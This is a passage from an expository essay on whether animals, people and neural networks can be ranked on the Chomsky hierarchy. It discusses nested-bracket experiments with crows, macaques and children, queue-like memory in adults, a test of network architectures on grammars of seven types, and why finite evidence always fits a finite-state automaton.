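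Every group beat chance, but comparing nested with crossed responses is more informative. The children produced 217 nested orders and 84 crossed ones, and the crows produced 80 nested and 38 crossed. The macaques produced 47 nested and 50 crossed, as they would if they had learned only how early each bracket came.

The macaques then trained on two more lists of new brackets and retook the test. Their share of nested responses hardly changed, at 49 of 200, but their crossed responses fell from 50 to 19. Two of the monkeys, Horatio and Beyoncé, now clearly preferred nested orders to crossed ones, while the third, Coltrane, kept each pair together. In a final experiment, the monkeys worked through 30 lists of brackets they had never seen. Any order earned a reward on the first five attempts at each list, and after that only nested orders did. On those first attempts, Beyoncé chose the nested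 order over the crossed one 34 times out of 50, while the other two showed no clear preference. Ferrigno and colleagues took this as an existence proof that a monkey can apply a nested order to new material, but left open how common the ability is.

The crows preferred nested orders without extra training. One produced them on 43.9% of transfer trials and the other on 31.4%. Their combined share was close to the children's and higher than the macaques' on the first test, but Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between the crows and the macaques after the macaques had additional training. Two crows and three macaques are too few to rank the species.

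### An associative explanation of the crows' success

In 2023, the psychologists Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot argued that ordinary associative learning could produce the crows' nested responses. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) goes through the argument peck by peck. Suppose a crow sees [ ] together with another pair of brackets for the first time.

1. The experimenters had drawn a border around every closing bracket, and bordered brackets had never come first or second in training. The crow therefore begins with the two unbordered brackets, say ( and then [.
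2. In training, the correct peck after [ had always been ]. The crow repeats that step.
3. The crow has also learned not to peck the same bracket twice, so it pecks the only one left, which is ).

The result is the nested sequence ( [ ] ), which the crow produced without needing to remember which bracket it had opened first.

Rey had already raised the problem of the borders when the crow study appeared. In Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*, Liao replied that a bird guided only by borders would produce as many mismatched orders as nested ones. That is true, but the full associative account also includes a second step, the learned link from [ to ], which favours the nested order.

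Liao and colleagues had foreseen such a mixed strategy and tried to rule it out with longer lists. They trained the crows on two lists of three pairs each, then mixed the pairs. The crows nested all three pairs on 579 of 1,343 trials (43%), compared with less than 1% expected from random pecking. They did so on 65% of trials where every pair kept its training position (outer, middle or inner), and on 31% of "joint" trials, where two pairs from the same position appeared together. Some joint trials, for example, combined both outer pairs with one middle pair. In that combination, no opening bracket had come directly before its partner in the three-pair training lists, although the middle pairs had been inner pairs in earlier two-pair lists.

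Lind and Jon-And think the associative explanation probably covers these results too, whereas Liao and colleagues consider the joint trials compelling evidence of recursion. The data do not settle the matter. A crow that remembered how early each bracket had come would place the middle pair in the centre and then have an even chance of closing the two outer pairs in the right order. That would explain why the crows did about half as well in the joint trials. But the same crow should have done much better when the two competing pairs had both been inner pairs, because it had learned which closing bracket followed each of them. Instead, the share of nested responses varied little with the position the experimenters had changed: 45.5% for inner pairs, 42.9% for middle pairs and 40.8% for outer pairs.

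An experimenter could separate the associative account from a nesting rule by training an animal on two pairs of brackets, then testing it on three pairs of unfamiliar ones, without borders or corrective feedback. Using new brackets removes the learned links between neighbours. The test needs three pairs because, with only two, a subject can touch both opening brackets, then the closing bracket that looks like a partner for the last one touched, then whatever remains. Beyoncé could have solved the new lists this way. With three pairs, two closing brackets remain after the innermost pair is complete, and the subject must recall which of their opening partners it touched later.

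Liao and colleagues knew that other researchers considered moving to deeper nesting the decisive test, but they did not attempt it because even children find it hard. The only evidence from another primate is slight and comes from doctoral research that Ferrigno completed in 2018, in which the one monkey tested applied some of what it had learned with four items to six items.

### Stacks, queues and the order adults find easier

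Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, gave adults a test of this kind and looked for signs of which kind of memory the adults used. Textbooks pair nested sequences with a stack, and many researchers have assumed that people use one. Ferrigno also leaned toward that view in 2020, after finding that children with better memory for digits produced more nested orders.

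Suppose a person has touched a blue star, a blue moon and a blue crown, in that order, and must now touch their red partners. A stack works like a pile of plates, where the last item added comes off first, so the order would be crown, moon, star. In a queue, the items come out in the order they went in, starting with the star.

| Memory | Nested order: crown, moon, star | Crossed order: star, moon, crown |
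|---|---|---|
| Stack | Take each item from the top | Move the whole pile to a second stack to reverse it, then take each item from the top |
| Queue | Step past two items to reach the crown, past one to reach the moon, then take the star | Take each item from the front |

A person using a stack should find nested sequences easier than crossed ones and touch the red items of a nested sequence at a steady pace. A person using a queue should find nested sequences harder and speed up over the red items, because each search is shorter than the one before.

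Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey recruited 100 adults online and assigned half to each order. Participants first learned two lists of four shapes by trial and error. They then received new shapes, in sets of four, six and eight, and made five attempts at each size before the experimenters corrected any mistakes. The last column of the table gives the share of correct sequences expected from someone who had learned only to touch blue before red.

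| Number of shapes | Nested, correct | Crossed, correct | Expected from "blue before red" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 79% | 86% | 50% |
| Six | 44% | 76% | 17% |
| Eight | 55% | 72% | 4% |

Many participants thus extended each order to lengths they had not practised, which the crow study did not test. The crossed order was easier than the nested order overall, and the difference was largest with six shapes. Some participants in the nested group had probably learned a rule that worked only for four shapes, such as making the first and last shapes match.

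The errors were consistent with this result. Participants in the nested group produced a fully crossed sequence on 16% of the uncorrected six-shape trials and 12% of the eight-shape trials, while those in the crossed group produced a fully nested sequence less than 1% of the time.

The timing data came only from sequences that participants completed without a mistake in the corrected trials that followed. People in the nested group took longer over the red shapes, and they sped up as they went. With six shapes, their times fell almost four times as steeply as the crossed group's, and with eight, more than twice as steeply. The same pattern appeared among participants who got over 80% of the sequences right, so not knowing the rule does not explain it. Psychologists see a similar pattern when people repeat a list of digits backwards, which is harder than repeating it forwards.

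Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey also fitted two computer models to all the corrected trials, including those that ended in an error. The queue model fitted the nested group much better. The stack model fitted the crossed group slightly better, because people paused longer before the first red shape as the lists grew, as they would if they were reversing a stack. But the nested group paused in the same way, even though someone using a stack would have had nothing to reverse in that task. Both groups also took longer to make their first touch with longer lists. People may have paused longer simply because they had more shapes to look over.

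They then used the queue model to estimate why people went wrong, and attributed errors to a wrong rule on about 12% of trials in the nested group and 6% in the crossed group. With eight shapes, they estimated memory slips at 12% and 8%. The nested order was therefore harder both to learn and to carry out. A queue may account for both difficulties. Someone who remembers the blue shapes in order can notice at once that the red ones repeat that order, but has to search the list several times to notice that they reverse it.

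### A reversal of the hierarchy

Emmon Bach, Colin Brown and William Marslen-Wilson had already found a similar result in natural language in 1986. In a sentence about Joanna helping the men teach Hans to feed the horses, Dutch can put the verbs in an order like "helped teach feed", which matches the order of Joanna, the men and Hans, so the pairs of nouns and verbs cross. Standard German uses an order like "feed teach helped", which nests the pairs. German speakers had more trouble understanding the nested sentences than Dutch speakers had with crossed sentences that meant the same.

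In the Chomsky hierarchy, unlimited nesting is context-free and unlimited crossing is context-sensitive, so crossed dependencies rank above nested ones. But people found crossing easier in both the Dutch–German comparison and the shape experiment. In a separate test by Ferrigno and Carey, children aged three and four did too. Using the hierarchy as Morgan's scale would therefore mean explaining a person's success by nesting before considering crossing, even though crossing is the order people default to before they work out the rule.

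A language's level in the hierarchy does not determine how much work a person does on a list of eight shapes, so there is no mathematical paradox here. A finite-state automaton with one unlimited queue is more powerful than a pushdown automaton, which has a stack. It can compute anything a Turing machine can, because it can keep moving items from the front of the queue to the back until it reaches the one it needs. The adults' memory was a queue of very limited length, so we can learn little about them from the formal power of an unlimited one. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey conclude that ease of learning depends on "processing complexity, not formal complexity".

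The reversal may not hold for every species. In 2020, Malassis, Dehaene and Fagot reported that baboons processed a context-free grammar but not a context-sensitive one. If baboons and people differ in this way, no single order of difficulty applies to both species.

Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey acknowledge several limits to their result. They studied only weak generative capacity, so they cannot tell whether participants grouped the shapes into units within units or just produced the right order. They tested at most eight shapes, and a finite-state automaton can handle nesting to a fixed depth, so they could not show that anyone had learned a rule without an upper limit. Participants also probably followed a rule they could state, such as "reverse the blue ones", whereas speakers cannot state most of the grammar they use.

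The pairs in the experiment had no meaning either. In "the cat the dog chased ran", the inner clause identifies which cat ran, but a pair of crowns adds no information about a pair of moons. Evidence from ordinary comprehension also counts against a queue. When Brian McElree and colleagues put extra clauses between a verb and the noun it went with, readers became less accurate but no slower at finding the noun, which suggests they could reach it directly without stepping through a list. People may use different kinds of memory for different tasks.

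### Memory for sequences as the human difference

Some researchers look for the difference between people and other animals in memory. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, collected 108 experiments in which birds and mammals of 14 species learned to tell one sequence of stimuli from another. The animals made systematic errors, such as confusing a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, or with green followed by green, sometimes after thousands of trials. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, found that bonobos had not learned to pick out one two-colour sequence from the other three after 2,400 trials.

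Ghirlanda and colleagues explain this by proposing that animals keep fading traces of what they have perceived but no record of the order. After an animal sees green and then red, the trace of red is stronger because it is more recent. The animal can use that difference to tell some sequences apart, but it will confuse those that leave similar traces. They propose that people can store the order itself.

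Lind and Jon-And suggest that other species may not have evolved such a memory because it gives an animal far more situations to learn about. An animal that can tell 20 stimuli apart and attends only to the present one has 20 situations to learn about. If it attends to the last three in order, it has 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. They limit the proposal to sequences that an animal perceives, because an animal can learn to perform a long series of actions by using the result of each action as the cue for the next. A macaque that has learned to touch eight pictures in order is therefore not a counterexample.

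Fading traces may also explain the results of some grammar experiments. In one, zebra finches learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. They then mostly ignored ABBA, so they had not learned to respond whenever the first and last sounds match. Lind and Jon-And point out that ABBA ends in BBA, one of the sequences the birds had learned to ignore, and that the most recent sounds leave the strongest traces. They also question the evidence that budgerigars can transfer the pattern XYX to new sounds. Some of that evidence came from trials in which the birds were rewarded for correct answers, and Lind and Jon-And argue that the rest is consistent with fading traces.

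Other researchers doubt that the gap is this wide. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, objected that earlier experiments used arbitrary sequences, which give an animal no reason to attend to order. In their version, an experimenter dropped a wad of paper and a treat into a tube. If the paper went in first, it stopped the treat from falling out of reach, so order had a visible consequence. People learned more easily when the task had this causal logic. Without it, children struggled until about age ten.

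The monkeys failed to complete the training. Only one of the 13 chimpanzees learned the task, after 324 trials, and too few finished the version without the causal logic to allow a comparison. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, correctly replied that their proposal predicts such slow learning. But the children's difficulty is a problem for any simple contrast between people and animals, because it suggests that experience and schooling contribute much of the human advantage. Jacobs, Persson and Gärdenfors, in *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck*, cite evidence that mammals and birds simulate events using internal models, and conclude that the limit on sequences affects less of animal cognition than Lind and Jon-And propose.

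If Lind and Jon-And are right, the adults in the shape experiment relied on a distinctively human ability, because a queue records order exactly. But this ability does not correspond to any Chomsky level. A finite-state automaton with a few states can tell AB from BA, AA and BB without error, so the task the bonobos failed belongs to the lowest level of the hierarchy.

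## The automata hierarchy as a common scale for brains and neural networks

The experiments with tamarins, crows and people place subjects on a scale by what they learn to recognise or produce. Another approach starts from the wiring of the nervous system and works out what kind of computing machine it is. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, sorted animal nervous systems into five types of organisation. Klein and Barron (2024), in *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata*, then proposed a way to place such systems on the hierarchy of automata. Artificial networks can also be placed on this hierarchy, so brains and machines would share one scale.

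### Five computational architectures

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 1995 that a few changes in the history of life, which they called major transitions, altered what could evolve afterwards. One example is the joining of independent genes into chromosomes. Barron and colleagues look for similar transitions in nervous systems and identify them with changes in computational architecture, meaning the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow from which a system builds its computations. Control flow is the path that information takes from sensation to movement, including which parts of the system influence which others.

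In the fruit fly's brain, information circulates through two-way loops that connect the sensory and motor systems. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, it passes mostly in one direction, from the senses through the brain to the muscles. The worm does have some feedback connections, so Barron and colleagues classify a brain by its overall pattern of information flow rather than by whether it contains any loops.

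| Architecture | Example | How information flows | What the architecture makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Through local links between sensors and muscles, with no brain | Getting used to a repeated stimulus; simple association |
| Centralised | Flatworm | Mainly one way, through a brain that directs the body | Combining several senses; generalising from examples |
| Recurrent | Insects | Later stages feed back into earlier ones | Working memory; linking events separated in time |
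| Laminated | Birds and other vertebrates | Several recurrent systems run in parallel and interact | Complex sequences of behaviour; predicting the results of actions over several timescales |
| Reflective | Humans | The system can represent and change its own control flow | Learning how to organise a task; using language to give and follow instructions |

Barron and colleagues use "laminated" for any brain with parallel recurrent systems that interact. This includes the brains of birds, whose forebrains consist of clusters of neurons instead of layers like those of the mammalian cortex. "Reflection" is a term from computer science for a program's ability to read and modify its own code.

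### Ranking what becomes possible

Scientists and philosophers had already proposed lists of cognitive transitions, but most of these lists ranked abilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, distinguished creatures that learn by conditioning, creatures that try out actions in an internal model, and creatures that also think with language. Barron and colleagues object that such lists are biased towards the abilities that make humans special. They also see a dilemma in explaining how a new ability arose. If it was useful at once, ordinary natural selection explains it, and the idea of a major transition is unnecessary. If it benefited only distant descendants, those benefits cannot explain why it evolved, because selection cannot act on future benefits.

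Their own account avoids the dilemma by separating the cause of a transition from its consequences. A new architecture spreads because it does an old job with fewer resources. The pressure to save energy is strong, since the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy. A recurrent network can send information through the same neurons several times, whereas a feed-forward network, in which information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, would need extra layers for the same work. Recurrence therefore saves neurons but takes more time. Later generations can evolve other uses for the loops, such as keeping a signal active after its stimulus has gone.

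Two animals on either side of a transition may thus behave similarly even though their descendants could evolve very differently, so Barron and colleagues rank architectures by what they allow to evolve. They call the transitions "cumulative but not progressive" because each depends on the one before but does not make an animal better. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a honeybee learns its way around after a few short flights. The researchers describe the result as a tree, "not a stack with humans at the top".

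This kind of ranking keeps Morgan's idea that later forms of mind develop out of earlier ones, but Morgan wanted to know whether a particular act, such as lifting a latch, required a higher faculty. An architecture's potential for future evolution does not settle that, though the architecture can make some explanations less likely. If an animal's control flow is almost entirely feed-forward, a researcher needs independent evidence before explaining its behaviour by signals that keep circulating in its brain.

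The number of transitions is also open to revision. Barron and colleagues say that many structural changes might count and that they chose five they consider especially important. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, adds a "transition zero" before the first neurons, when unspecialised cells began to coordinate their behaviour. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, accepts the scheme as coherent but finds it underdeveloped on how brains develop and how animals interact with their surroundings. Saberi points out that what counts as an efficient brain depends heavily on where the animal lives. The four Chomsky levels are less open to revision because they have exact definitions.

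### From wiring to a class of automaton

Memory links the two schemes. *Toward the quantification of cognition* (Granger, 2020) describes any computing system as a finite-state machine that carries out steps, plus a store that it can read from and write to. On this description, the classes of automata differ only in their stores, so a Turing machine without its tape is a finite-state machine. Barron and colleagues build on this, suggesting that brains similarly differ in the memory and other resources they have for directing control flow. A brain's wiring shapes what it can retain and how it can use that information, so wiring should also affect where the brain falls on the hierarchy.

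If this reasoning is right, a brain and an artificial network can belong to the same class whatever they are made of. Granger compares two adding machines, one built from gears and the other from transistors. They belong to the same class because they compute the same thing, even if they use different steps. Artificial networks could also supply evidence about brains, because an experimenter can train hundreds of networks that differ only in their connections, while nobody can rerun evolution with and without recurrence. Klein and Barron rely on such research to connect structure with architecture in natural systems.

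They place a system in the hierarchy by its "effective computational architecture". In *Explaining Neural Transitions through Resource Constraints*, Klein (2021) asks why evolution would replace one design with another when very different designs can be formally equivalent. For example, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function of a fixed set of inputs if it has enough neurons. Klein argues that brains compete for time, space and energy, so a design can win by doing the same computation with less. An effective architecture is therefore best understood as what a system can do with the resources it actually has.

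This makes the comparison realistic, but it also makes a system's level depend on which limits the researcher imposes. Many designs reach the same level if neurons are unlimited, while no brain exceeds a finite-state automaton if every physical limit is included, because a brain has only finite memory. To put one brain at the regular level and another above it, a researcher has to keep some limits and ignore others, and must justify that choice on grounds outside the hierarchy.

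The five architectures do not correspond neatly to the four Chomsky levels either. *Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, a blog post by a developer of a benchmark for sequence learning, reports that nerve nets and central brains are both finite-state on Klein and Barron's scheme. Adding feedback does not necessarily move a system to a higher level. If each neuron can take only a finite number of values, a recurrent network of fixed size has a finite number of states and is therefore still a finite-state automaton. Reaching the context-free level requires a memory that can grow.

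Granger nevertheless places the human mind at a definite level, that of nested stack automata, whose stacks can contain further stacks. These are more powerful than pushdown automata but much less powerful than Turing machines. He places other animals no higher than the context-free level. Much of his evidence comes from studies of the grammars that human languages require. He combines it with the finding that the parts of a human brain have the sizes one would predict for a primate brain of its overall size. He therefore looks for the source of human abilities in the growth of circuits that humans share with other primates, especially the loops between the cortex and the hippocampus.

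Granger warns against confusing automata with the mechanisms of the brain, and a nested stack would also describe only some of what people do. The adults who memorised lists of shapes behaved more as though they were using a queue than a stack. Granger also compares people with and without writing materials. Someone who can barely multiply two nine-digit numbers mentally can do it easily on paper, because paper adds a memory that the person can write to and read back. The level therefore depends on the person, the task and the tools available, which a single label for the species leaves out.

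### A test with three kinds of network

In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) directly tested the proposed link between wiring and grammar. They created grammars of seven types, of which five were regular, ordered along the finer scale within the regular languages, one was context-free and one was context-sensitive. For each grammar they generated 500 grammatical and 500 ungrammatical strings, each 12 letters long and drawn from a six-letter alphabet. They trained networks on most of the strings to tell grammatical from ungrammatical ones, then tested them on the rest.

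The feed-forward networks received all 12 letters at once. The recurrent networks moved a window along the string one letter at a time and updated an internal state at each step. The window was between 1 and 12 letters wide, depending on the network. Recurrent networks are hard to train because the signal that corrects their weights tends to fade as it travels back through the steps, so Voudouris and colleagues also tested gated recurrent networks, which have components that control how much of the previous state carries over to the next. All three kinds had between 32 and 512 neurons, in multiples of 32, and one to three hidden layers.

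They analysed the scores with a beta regression, which is suited to outcomes that are proportions. They used it to estimate how well each kind of network would do on each type of grammar if size, depth and the other features were the same. The table shows the estimated percentage of test strings classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and the difference between gated and feed-forward networks in percentage points.

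| Grammar type | What makes a string grammatical | Feed-forward | Recurrent | Gated recurrent | Gated minus feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | Every short run of letters is on a permitted list | 96.49 | 95.52 | 97.81 | +1.32 |
| Locally testable | In addition, certain short runs must appear | 91.20 | 88.12 | 93.20 | +2.00 |
| Threshold testable | Certain runs must appear exactly once | 92.53 | 89.16 | 93.74 | +1.21 |
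| Threshold testable with order | Those runs must also appear in a set order | 92.72 | 90.33 | 93.38 | +0.66 |
| Monadic second-order | A block of letters repeats a number of times divisible by two, or by three | 86.83 | 87.11 | 89.63 | +2.80 |
| Context-free | The second half copies or mirrors the first, or its letters pair with those of the first | 92.53 | 91.59 | 95.46 | +2.93 |
| Context-sensitive | Letters in three successive parts match one another | 92.77 | 93.23 | 96.50 | +3.73 |

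### What recurrence added

The gated networks did best on every type of grammar. Their lead over the feed-forward networks was 1.32 points on the simplest type and 3.73 on the context-sensitive type. The lead fell to 0.66 points on the fourth type, but it was larger on each of the last three types than on any of the first four.

Plain recurrent networks did worse than feed-forward ones on most grammar types, probably because they were hard to train. But they too did relatively better on the harder grammars. They trailed the feed-forward networks by up to 3.37 points on the first four types, then led by 0.28 points on the monadic second-order type, trailed by 0.94 on the context-free type and led by 0.46 on the context-sensitive type. Feedback connections were of little use until the gates made them trainable, and Voudouris and colleagues compare this training problem to the barrier that makes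 evolutionary transitions rare.

Recurrence therefore seems to help more on the more demanding grammars, as one would expect from Barron and colleagues' account. The trend is less clear when the gain is measured as a proportion of errors. Gated networks made 38% fewer errors than feed-forward networks on the simplest type of grammar, 21% fewer on the monadic second-order type, 39% fewer on the context-free type and 52% fewer on the context-sensitive type. All the networks were already close to perfect on the simplest grammars, so a small gain in points there removed a large share of the remaining errors.

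The estimates also depend on window width. Recurrent networks had an advantage mainly when they read the string in small pieces, and Voudouris and colleagues report that a recurrent network reading all 12 letters at once had no advantage over a feed-forward network. Feed-forward networks always saw the whole string, so the regression's estimate of the effect of window width comes only from the recurrent networks.

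*Sequential Structure All the Way Down* presents the widening gap as confirmation that changes in architecture correspond to real boundaries of computational ability, but the scores do not show such a boundary. Feed-forward networks still classified almost 93% of the context-sensitive strings correctly, far above the 50% expected from guessing. The gated networks learned more of the pattern from the same limited training, but the study measured this learning at only one string length. Other researchers have tested networks on longer strings in larger training studies.

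### Difficulty did not follow the hierarchy

A grammar's level in the hierarchy did not determine how hard it was to learn. The hardest type for all three kinds of network was monadic second-order, on which they scored between about 87% and 90%, even though this type is regular and so ranks below both the context-free and context-sensitive types. The context-sensitive type, the highest in the study, was the second easiest for all three.

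Voudouris and colleagues suggest that their strings were too short for the monadic second-order grammars. To classify a string under these grammars, a network has to find a repeating block and work out how many times it repeats. In a 12-letter string, a six-letter block appears only twice, which gives the network little chance to detect a cycle. The networks did especially badly on these grammars when reading through a narrow window.

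The short strings are a better explanation than circuit theory, although the study did not vary their length to check. Circuit theory classes some regular languages, such as parity, as hard, but this would apply most naturally to networks that process the whole string in parallel. Regular languages were also hardest for the recurrent networks.

Short strings also made the higher levels easier than their rank in the hierarchy implies. Because the length was fixed at 12, a network could use a finite-state strategy, comparing letters a set distance apart. The matching letters were six places apart in the paired context-free strings but only four apart in the context-sensitive ones, which may help explain why the networks did better on the context-sensitive strings, despite their higher level.

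The labels are also approximate. The context-free type included strings whose second half copied the first, a pattern that a stack cannot handle when strings can be arbitrarily long. Voudouris and colleagues included this pattern because telling copies from mirror images is the same classification problem whichever of the two counts as grammatical. In the context-free type's paired strings, the first letter went with the seventh, the second with the eighth, and so on. This crossed order generally belongs above the context-free level. So the last two rows of the table do not cleanly separate two levels of the hierarchy, and the small difference between them is weak evidence about either level.

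### Lamination

Voudouris and colleagues also tested the fourth of the five architectures by building a laminated version of each network, with hidden layers divided into two channels that stayed separate until the final layer. Lamination raised the estimated score of feed-forward networks by 0.08 points, but lowered that of plain recurrent networks by 0.86 and that of gated networks by 0.07. It changed scores on the four simplest grammar types by no more than 0.16 points, but lowered them by 0.48 on the monadic second-order type, 0.36 on the context-free type and 0.54 on the context-sensitive type.

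Voudouris and colleagues conclude that a more complex structure does not improve performance by itself, and that laminated networks probably need another mechanism to coordinate their channels. Their networks had no such mechanism, whereas Barron and colleagues define a laminated brain as one whose parallel systems interact. For instance, the cortex and the cerebellum constantly exchange signals as an animal refines a movement. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether lamination helped vertebrates.

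Voudouris and colleagues suggest that lamination may help with other tasks, such as learning songs or making simple tools, or with strings longer than those used in training. If it helps only with tasks like songs and tools, a scale that ranks architectures by the grammars whose strings they can recognise would miss the change that separates a bird's brain from an insect's in the scheme the scale was meant to measure.

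## Why a finite record of behaviour always fits the lowest class

Every experiment on monkeys, birds or neural networks ends after a finite number of trials, and some finite-state automaton fits any finite set of results. Better test strings can rule out particular automata but never all of them. A researcher who turned Morgan's canon into the rule "choose the lowest Chomsky class that fits the evidence" would therefore choose the regular languages every time.

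### A machine for any finite list

Such an automaton has a single starting state. Each string on the list has a chain of states leading from it, one for each letter, and the last state in the chain is accepting. Strings that begin alike share the first part of their chains. The machine moves to a reject state whenever the letters read so far do not begin any string on the list. Because the list and each string on it are finite, the machine has a finite number of states. It accepts exactly the strings on the list, so every finite language is regular. The machine is in effect a lookup table, since it only compares its input with stored examples.

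Real subjects are less consistent than this. A zebra finch, for example, may respond to a string on some presentations but not on others. The construction still works if each entry contains everything the subject has encountered so far in the session, together with its next response. Two presentations of the same string then produce different entries because different events came before them.

The finer grades within the regular languages collapse in the same way, because a sliding window wider than the longest string can check the whole string at once. The circuit classes also collapse, because they are defined by limits on how fast a circuit's size and depth may grow with input length, and such limits exclude nothing when there are only finitely many lengths. Even the context-sensitive grammars in the 12-letter experiment were regular over strings of that length.

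If the scale is the Chomsky hierarchy and the evidence is a finite record, no behaviour can force a researcher above the lowest class, although Morgan expected that some behaviour would.

### Counting the states

However, the automaton may have to be very large. To recognise A^n B^n for every n from 1 to N, it needs N + 1 states to record how many A's it has read, from none to N. After the first B, it only has to track how many B's remain, from 0 to N − 1, which takes another N states. The reject state brings the total to 2N + 2. No smaller automaton with a move for every letter in each state will work, because each of these states has a different set of continuations that would complete a string. For the starlings' strings, where n went up to four, ten states are enough.

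The number of states grows much faster when each closing item has to match its own opening item, as in the bracket task. The automaton's state must record which items are open and in what order. With three types of pair and nests up to three deep, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible sequences of opening items, including the empty one. After the first closing item, there are 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 possible sequences of items still open. That makes 53 states, or 54 with the reject state. With k types of pair and a maximum depth of D, the total grows as k^D.

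| Maximum depth | States for one type of pair (A^n B^n) | States for three types of pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 54 |
| 5 | 12 | 486 |
| 10 | 22 | 118,098 |

A context-free grammar for the three-type nests has the same six rules whatever the depth. For each type of pair, one rule puts another nest inside it and one leaves it empty. The matching pushdown automaton also stays the same size. Both cover nests of unlimited depth, but a researcher can add a limit as a single number.

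### Size as a second criterion

Researchers can prefer a higher class on finite evidence if it gives a shorter explanation. If a subject correctly completes nests ten deep, a pushdown explanation with six rules and a depth limit is far shorter than a table of 118,098 states. But this ranking weighs class against description length, and it favours the pushdown explanation only because that explanation is shorter. Morgan refused to defend his canon by appealing to simplicity.

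The finite-state explanation looks extravagant if size is measured by the entries in the machine's table of moves, but not if it is measured by bits of memory. A machine with 118,098 states has an enormous table, yet it needs only 17 bits to record which state it is in. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) works out the number of states and the memory needed for a related language, in which a new bracket may open after another has closed. With k types of bracket and a maximum depth of m, the number of states grows roughly as k^(m+1), while the memory needed grows only as m log k.

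A dispute over gibbon song depended on this choice. Morita and Koda (2019), in *Superregular grammars do not provide additional explanatory power*, fitted context-free grammars to recorded songs. These grammars explained the songs no better than regular ones but used fewer rules. Earlier work on human language had found the same pattern, so they concluded that nobody could yet reject the hypothesis that gibbon song and human language have the same type of grammar.

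De Santo and Rawski replied that every regular language also has a context-free grammar, so it is trivial that gibbon song has one. The shorter grammar also needs a machine with a stack, and they considered any claim about compactness uninterpretable unless it specifies what memory the animal has, which is what the research was supposed to discover.

*Difficulties in analysing animal song under formal language theory framework* recommends judging models by how probable they make the observed songs. This avoids the idealisations of formal language theory but does not rule out a lookup table, because a list of the recorded songs with their frequencies makes the record at least as probable as any grammar does. To penalise the table, a researcher has to either test it on songs that were not used to build it or count its length against it.

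### How large the gap can be

Theorists have measured how much longer a description can become when it has to use a weaker device. The increase can be large even for a single string. For example, a grammar with 21 rules can generate just one string of 1,048,576 A's if the first 20 rules each replace a symbol with two copies of the next symbol and the last replaces the final symbol with A. A finite-state automaton needs more than a million states to recognise that string, because it can only keep count by moving to a new state after each letter.

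For regular languages in general, no computable function limits the gap. Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer proved this in 1971. Whatever formula someone proposes for the largest automaton that a grammar of a given size could require, some grammar for a regular language will exceed it. Salomaa, Salomaa and Smith (2024), in *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata*, trace many later proofs of this kind to an idea of Juris Hartmanis, which works as follows:

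1. Take a Turing machine that eventually halts, and write out its complete run as one long string.
2. Consider all the strings that are not a correct record of that run. With a suitable way of writing the run, a context-free grammar not much larger than the machine's program can generate them, because each contains at least one local error.
3. This language leaves out only one string, so it is regular. But a finite-state automaton has to identify the missing string exactly, which takes at least as many states as the run has letters.
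4. No computable function of a program's size limits how long a halting program can run. If one did, a machine could solve the halting problem by waiting that long.

The language in this proof is infinite, so the result doesn't carry over to a finite record. If a grammar generates only finitely many strings, a program can list them all and construct the smallest automaton that accepts them. The gap is then computable, though it can still be exponential, as in the example with 21 rules.

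The type of pushdown automaton also matters. A deterministic one never has a choice of moves. *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes Stearns's 1967 proof that converting such a machine into a finite-state automaton, when possible, increases its size by at most a computable amount. Leslie Valiant later reduced the bound to a double exponential, which matches Meyer and Fischer's lower bound.

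The number of states needed can also differ greatly between types of automaton within the lowest class. One example is the task of recognising strings of A's and B's in which the tenth letter from the end is an A. A deterministic automaton that reads once from left to right must track the last ten letters, which takes 1,024 states. A nondeterministic one can guess which A is the tenth from the end and then count, which takes 11. A deterministic automaton that can move in both directions can go to the end and count back, which takes about a dozen.

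William Sakoda and Michael Sipser asked in 1978 whether deterministic two-way automata can always match nondeterministic ones with only polynomially more states, and conjectured that they cannot. In 2024, Salomaa and colleagues described the question as still open. In October 2026, OpenAI released a result by one of its internal models, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as "Exponential state costs for two-way automata", a title consistent with the conjecture. Both kinds of automaton recognise exactly the regular languages, so they share the same Chomsky level however much they differ in size.

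### Infinity, competence and performance

Linguists avoid the finite-language argument by treating a natural language as an infinite set of sentences, each of finite length. Fitch and Friederici give the usual justification, that a speaker can lengthen any sentence by putting "John thinks that" in front of it. They acknowledge that a child hears only finitely many sentences and that most proofs placing a language above the regular level would fail without the assumption of infinity. They quote Chomsky's defence that the assumption simplifies the description. So description length was already part of the argument for placing human language above the regular level.

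Linguists relate this ideal to real speakers by distinguishing competence from performance. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the rules, and performance is what the speaker does with that knowledge under limits of memory, time and attention. An English speaker who gets lost in a sentence with four nested clauses may know a rule that permits the sentence but have too little memory to apply it.

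One objection is that computers, like brains, are finite. A computer with one gigabyte of memory and no outside storage has at most 2^8,000,000,000 memory states, so it too is a finite-state automaton. On this view, a claim about unlimited competence does not describe any real machine.

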